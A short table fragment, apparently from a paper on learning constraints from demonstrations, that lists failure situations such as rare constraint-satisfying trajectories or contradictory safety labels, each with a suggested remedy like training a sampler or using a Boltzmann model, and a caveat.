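| Too few trajectories obey a shortlisted constraint | Train a sampler under that constraint | Separate training for each candidate |
| An optimiser finds a much better return than any in the batch | Aim the sampler at that trajectory, or rank by planning | The optimiser may also miss good routes |
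| The demonstrator hardly ever errs and the candidates' best returns differ clearly | Rank by constrained planning | No allowance for the number of alternatives |
| Hard safety labels contradict one another | Return to the Boltzmann model, or allow a cost tolerance | Requires βd or a bound on the error |
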